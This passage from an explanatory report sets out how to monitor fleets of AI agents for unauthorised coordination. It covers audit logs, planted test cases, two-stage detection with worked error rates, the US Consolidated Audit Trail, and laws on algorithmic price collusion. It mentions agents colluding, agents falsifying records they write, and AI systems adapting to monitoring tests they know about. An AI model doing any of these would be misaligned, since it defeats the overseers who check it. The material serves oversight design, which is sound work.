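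### Deciding in advance what would count

Analysts should write down the pattern they are looking for, and the threshold for reporting it, before they see the records. Otherwise they can keep trying measures until one gives a result. If they try 20 unrelated measures on records of normal behaviour, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analysts cannot specify in advance behaviour that nobody has imagined, but they can explore one month's records freely and then test what they find on the next month's.

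An investigator needs a comparison population, a similar group in which the behaviour is absent or impossible. Without one, she cannot tell how similar systems look when they are not coordinating. A company can run copies of the same model on the same tasks with no way to reach one another. If 60% of these isolated copies choose the same file name, seeing that name throughout the fleet is not evidence of contact.

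### Records that join up

Each agent needs a lasting identity, with a record of the model it uses and the person or company that operates it. Without these records, six names belonging to one operator can look like six rivals colluding, and an agent and the successor that receives its notes can look unrelated. Knowing who the operators are also lets a regulator count the independent decision-makers in a market.

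The company should also log which agents wrote and read each shared file or message. Without such a log, reviewers can miss a division of labour, and they can rarely tell whether a habit spread between agents or arose in each independently. The system that hosts the files and messages should keep the log, because agents can falsify records they write. Its servers also need closely synchronised clocks. If two servers' clocks differ by 100 milliseconds, nobody can tell which of two agents acted first when their actions were 50 milliseconds apart.

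### Planted cases and deliberate disturbances

A company can measure recall by planting cases. It might instruct some agents to coordinate in a safe copy of the system, then mix their transcripts with the rest without telling the reviewers. If it plants no cases, a search that finds nothing may mean only that the search doesn't work.

A handful of planted cases is too few to measure recall, the share of cases that reviewers find. If they find 7 out of 10, the true recall could be from about 35% to 93%. If they find 36 out of 50, the range narrows to about 58% to 84%. Recall is probably lower for real cases than for planted ones, because people can plant only the kinds of behaviour they have thought of.

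To learn what causes a pattern, the company has to change something for a randomly chosen group and compare the result with a control group. For example, it could cut off shared storage for a random tenth of its groups of agents for a day. If the pattern continues in those groups, a common cause becomes more likely. With pricing software, a regulator could have some shops receive rivals' prices an hour late. Such tests may leave some customers worse off, but without them people can argue about causes for years, as they have over German petrol prices.

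### People to check and people to act

The programme needs a review budget from the start. Without one, staff will ignore alerts or raise the threshold until the number of alerts is convenient.

Outsiders need enough access to choose their own samples. If the company chooses for them, they may misunderstand what happened, as METR did until OpenAI gave it a wider set of transcripts.

Finally, someone must have the power to act on the findings, whether by stopping a run, withdrawing a product or changing a market's rules, because otherwise the programme only records harm.

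### A design with numbers

Suppose a company has 20 million agent runs a month, in 100,000 groups of 200 that share a storage system. In 100 of these groups, the agents are coordinating without permission.

The company searches in two stages, as Anthropic did in its wider scan. First, software looks for unusual strings that appear in more than one run. It catches 90% of the coordinating groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A language model then reads all the transcripts from the flagged groups. It catches 80% of the coordinating groups among them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. People spend four hours on each remaining group.

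| | 100 coordinating groups | 10 coordinating groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating groups the software flags | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent groups the software flags | 999 | 1,000 |
| Coordinating groups that reach people | 72 | about 7 |
| Innocent groups that reach people | 50 | 50 |
| Precision at that point | 59% | 13% |
| Staff hours a month | 488 | 229 |
| Staff hours per true case | 7 | 32 |

In the first case, the company needs about three full-time reviewers. When the base rate falls tenfold, their workload falls by only about half, because the number of false alarms hardly changes. Reviewers now spend nearly five times as many hours per true case, and seven out of eight groups they review are innocent, so they may stop trusting the alerts.

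The company would have to cut the language model's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% to restore the original precision. It should measure that rate on innocent groups that the software has flagged, because those look more suspicious than other innocent groups.

Recall is 72% in both cases (0.9 × 0.8), assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. If the company found nothing in a month, it could be fairly confident that no more than about four groups were coordinating (3 ÷ 0.72). Without planted cases, it would not know its recall and could not calculate this limit.

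### The American stock market's audit trail

The nearest working precedent is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for American shares and options. Regulators wanted it because they had struggled to explain the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC's chair said in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012) that dozens of specialists needed four months to analyse a few hours of trading.

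The difficulty was that each market kept its own records. The NASD agreed to build an audit trail in 1996, in its settlement with the SEC after the Nasdaq dealers' case. That system at first covered only Nasdaq shares, and the options exchanges later built a separate one.

The Consolidated Audit Trail database records when a customer or broker places an order and every later change, cancellation, transfer and trade. Each firm that handles the order attaches an identifier, and the database links these identifiers into a chain, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains. Customer codes let regulators follow one customer's trading across several brokers. Monitoring a fleet of AI agents would require the same kind of lasting identities and linked records.

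The SEC proposed the rule within three weeks of the crash and adopted it in 2012, but did not approve the exchanges' plan for the database until November 2016. The SEC's (2012) timetable gave the smallest brokers up to three years after that approval to start reporting.

| | Original expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Late 2019 | July 2024 |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
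| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million budgeted for 2025, $156 million for 2026 |

Privacy has been contentious throughout. The original plan required customers' names, addresses and social security numbers. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the personal details they already held. Regulators can still track a customer by code, but must ask the broker for the name.

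Critics still object to the system. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce called it "perilous to privacy" in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* (2026). *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association, an industry group, described it as "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

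The other long dispute is about who pays. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each transaction evenly among three parties, including the exchange and the buyer's broker. Opponents challenged the funding in court again in March 2026.

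On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed using money from Congress to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Comments are open until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had already warned in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027.

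Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, supports the SEC's takeover of the trade-tracking database and calls it the agency's most important tool against crime on Wall Street. But the group worries that yearly budget decisions could weaken the system, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026).

A similar database for AI agents would be harder to build. Share orders have a standard form and pass through firms that the SEC already regulates, yet the audit trail took 14 years. It also records what a trading program did but not why, so to learn the reason, investigators would still need to see how the program responds to disturbances or have access to the program itself.

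### What the law allows now

No single law gives anyone all the powers such a programme needs. For recommenders, the best access to data comes from Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand data to check whether a platform complies with the Act, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. Detailed rules for researchers' requests took effect on 29 October 2025. But Article 40 doesn't let researchers make a platform run a new experiment, such as one that uses a year-long control group to test whether its recommender changes people's tastes.

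Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This makes it the closest of these laws to population-level monitoring, but each company monitors only its own systems. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not ordinary retail pricing, advertising bids or video recommendations.

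Article 73 requires the same companies to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. An incident counts only if it involves serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights, so companies would not have to report a harmless-looking message board.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most rules for high-risk systems would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. With that delay, Articles 72 and 73 would cover few systems before the new dates.

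Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further on pricing, announcing in *AI and collusion* (March 2026) that it was "actively screening for algorithmic collusion". The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and can fine firms up to 10% of their annual turnover. It may also be able to remedy coordinated pricing without deciding whether the firms had an agreement, which matters most when programs have learned to coordinate by themselves. But the announcement doesn't name the markets being screened or give error rates, so outsiders cannot judge whether the screening works.

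The CMA's first case of 2026 in this area concerns people sharing information. According to *Pricing tools in the crosshairs* (Eichlin, Plötz and colleagues, 2026), the CMA opened an investigation on 2 March into whether three hotel chains had exchanged sensitive data through an analytics company.

American law also deals mainly with shared software. Since 1 January 2026, California has banned firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or from coercing others to adopt the prices it sets. The ban covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. The state also made such cases easier to bring.

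Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. Another New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Neither law gives the state a regular supply of pricing records, and neither clearly covers two firms whose separate programs have learned not to undercut each other.

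Courts would struggle to remedy such a case. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, argues that American courts should ban shared pricing algorithms that raise prices above the competitive level. But he notes that tacit agreements have become very hard to prove, and recounts the old objection that judges cannot order firms to ignore their competitors' prices. A ban on shared software avoids that objection but would not cover programs that firms run separately. A regulator might limit how quickly those programs receive rivals' prices, since Conjeaud and colleagues found that this information helped programs collude.

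Apart from stock market regulators, hardly anyone can routinely see activity across companies. A competition authority can demand records from every firm in a market, but normally does so only after opening an inquiry. Private companies often have a wider view. A pricing vendor can see all its customers, an advertising platform can see all its bidders, and a cloud provider can see agents from many operators. But these companies may profit from what they see, or lose business by reporting it, so they cannot replace an independent monitor. No public body appears to combine records from different AI companies' agents.

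### Privacy, secrecy, cost and evasion

AI agents' transcripts can be more revealing than share orders, because they include what users wrote. A monitor can reduce the intrusion by starting with automated searches and opening only the transcripts in suspicious groups. In the worked design, about 99% of the transcripts go unread by any person or language model. The software still has to search them all, so someone must keep the whole collection secure.

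Companies also worry about trade secrets. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if it would expose these secrets. Outsiders could work at the company's offices, as METR did at OpenAI, or query a copy of a pricing program without seeing its code. These arrangements protect secrets, but they must not let the company choose the evidence.

Large companies can justify the cost more easily than small ones. The Consolidated Audit Trail's 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 for every million events it recorded in 2024, and three reviewers are a small expense for a company with 20 million agent runs a month. A small shop could not afford its own programme, but the vendor of its pricing software could monitor all the vendor's customers together, and an outside body could check the results.

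AI systems may adapt to tests they know about. A company should therefore keep monitoring alerts out of its training rewards and regularly change some of its tests without announcing them. It can give an outside body a sealed copy of its thresholds and publish it later to show that it chose them in advance. Random disturbances, such as cutting contact between agents, are harder to evade, because agents that depend on one another have to respond unless they can tell that it is a test.

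### When publication raises prices

Publishing records can let outsiders check a market, but it can also help firms coordinate. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studies what happened after Denmark's competition authority decided, in October 1993, to publish the prices that individual concrete plants actually charged. Concrete makers had been giving customers secret discounts, and the authority hoped buyers would use the published prices to bargain.

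From April 1994, the authority published prices for two grades of concrete at 18 plants. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. At four plants in and around Aarhus, prices rose by 20% to 25% between April and July. Those plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but by late 1995 they differed by only about 2% to 4%. Albaek and colleagues concluded that price competition weakened because each firm could now see its rivals' discounts.

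They also considered ordinary explanations for the jump. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But production was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, the plants had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of their capacity. Cement, the main raw material, had become cheaper. A shortage or higher costs therefore seem unlikely to explain the jump.

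The study lacked a proper comparison population, because it had no prices from regions where the authority published nothing, and the authority refused to share its earlier data. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where only half the plants were in the published sample, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. This fits the study's explanation, though three regions are too few to confirm it.

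The Danish authority stopped publishing concrete prices in December 1996, after finding that the gap between list prices and real prices had narrowed only because real prices had risen. The figures were typically three months old when they appeared, so a short delay may not prevent the problem. A safer arrangement is to give firm-level records only to regulators and vetted researchers, and to publish totals that don't reveal any one firm's prices. Germany's live database of petrol prices instead makes individual firms' prices public.
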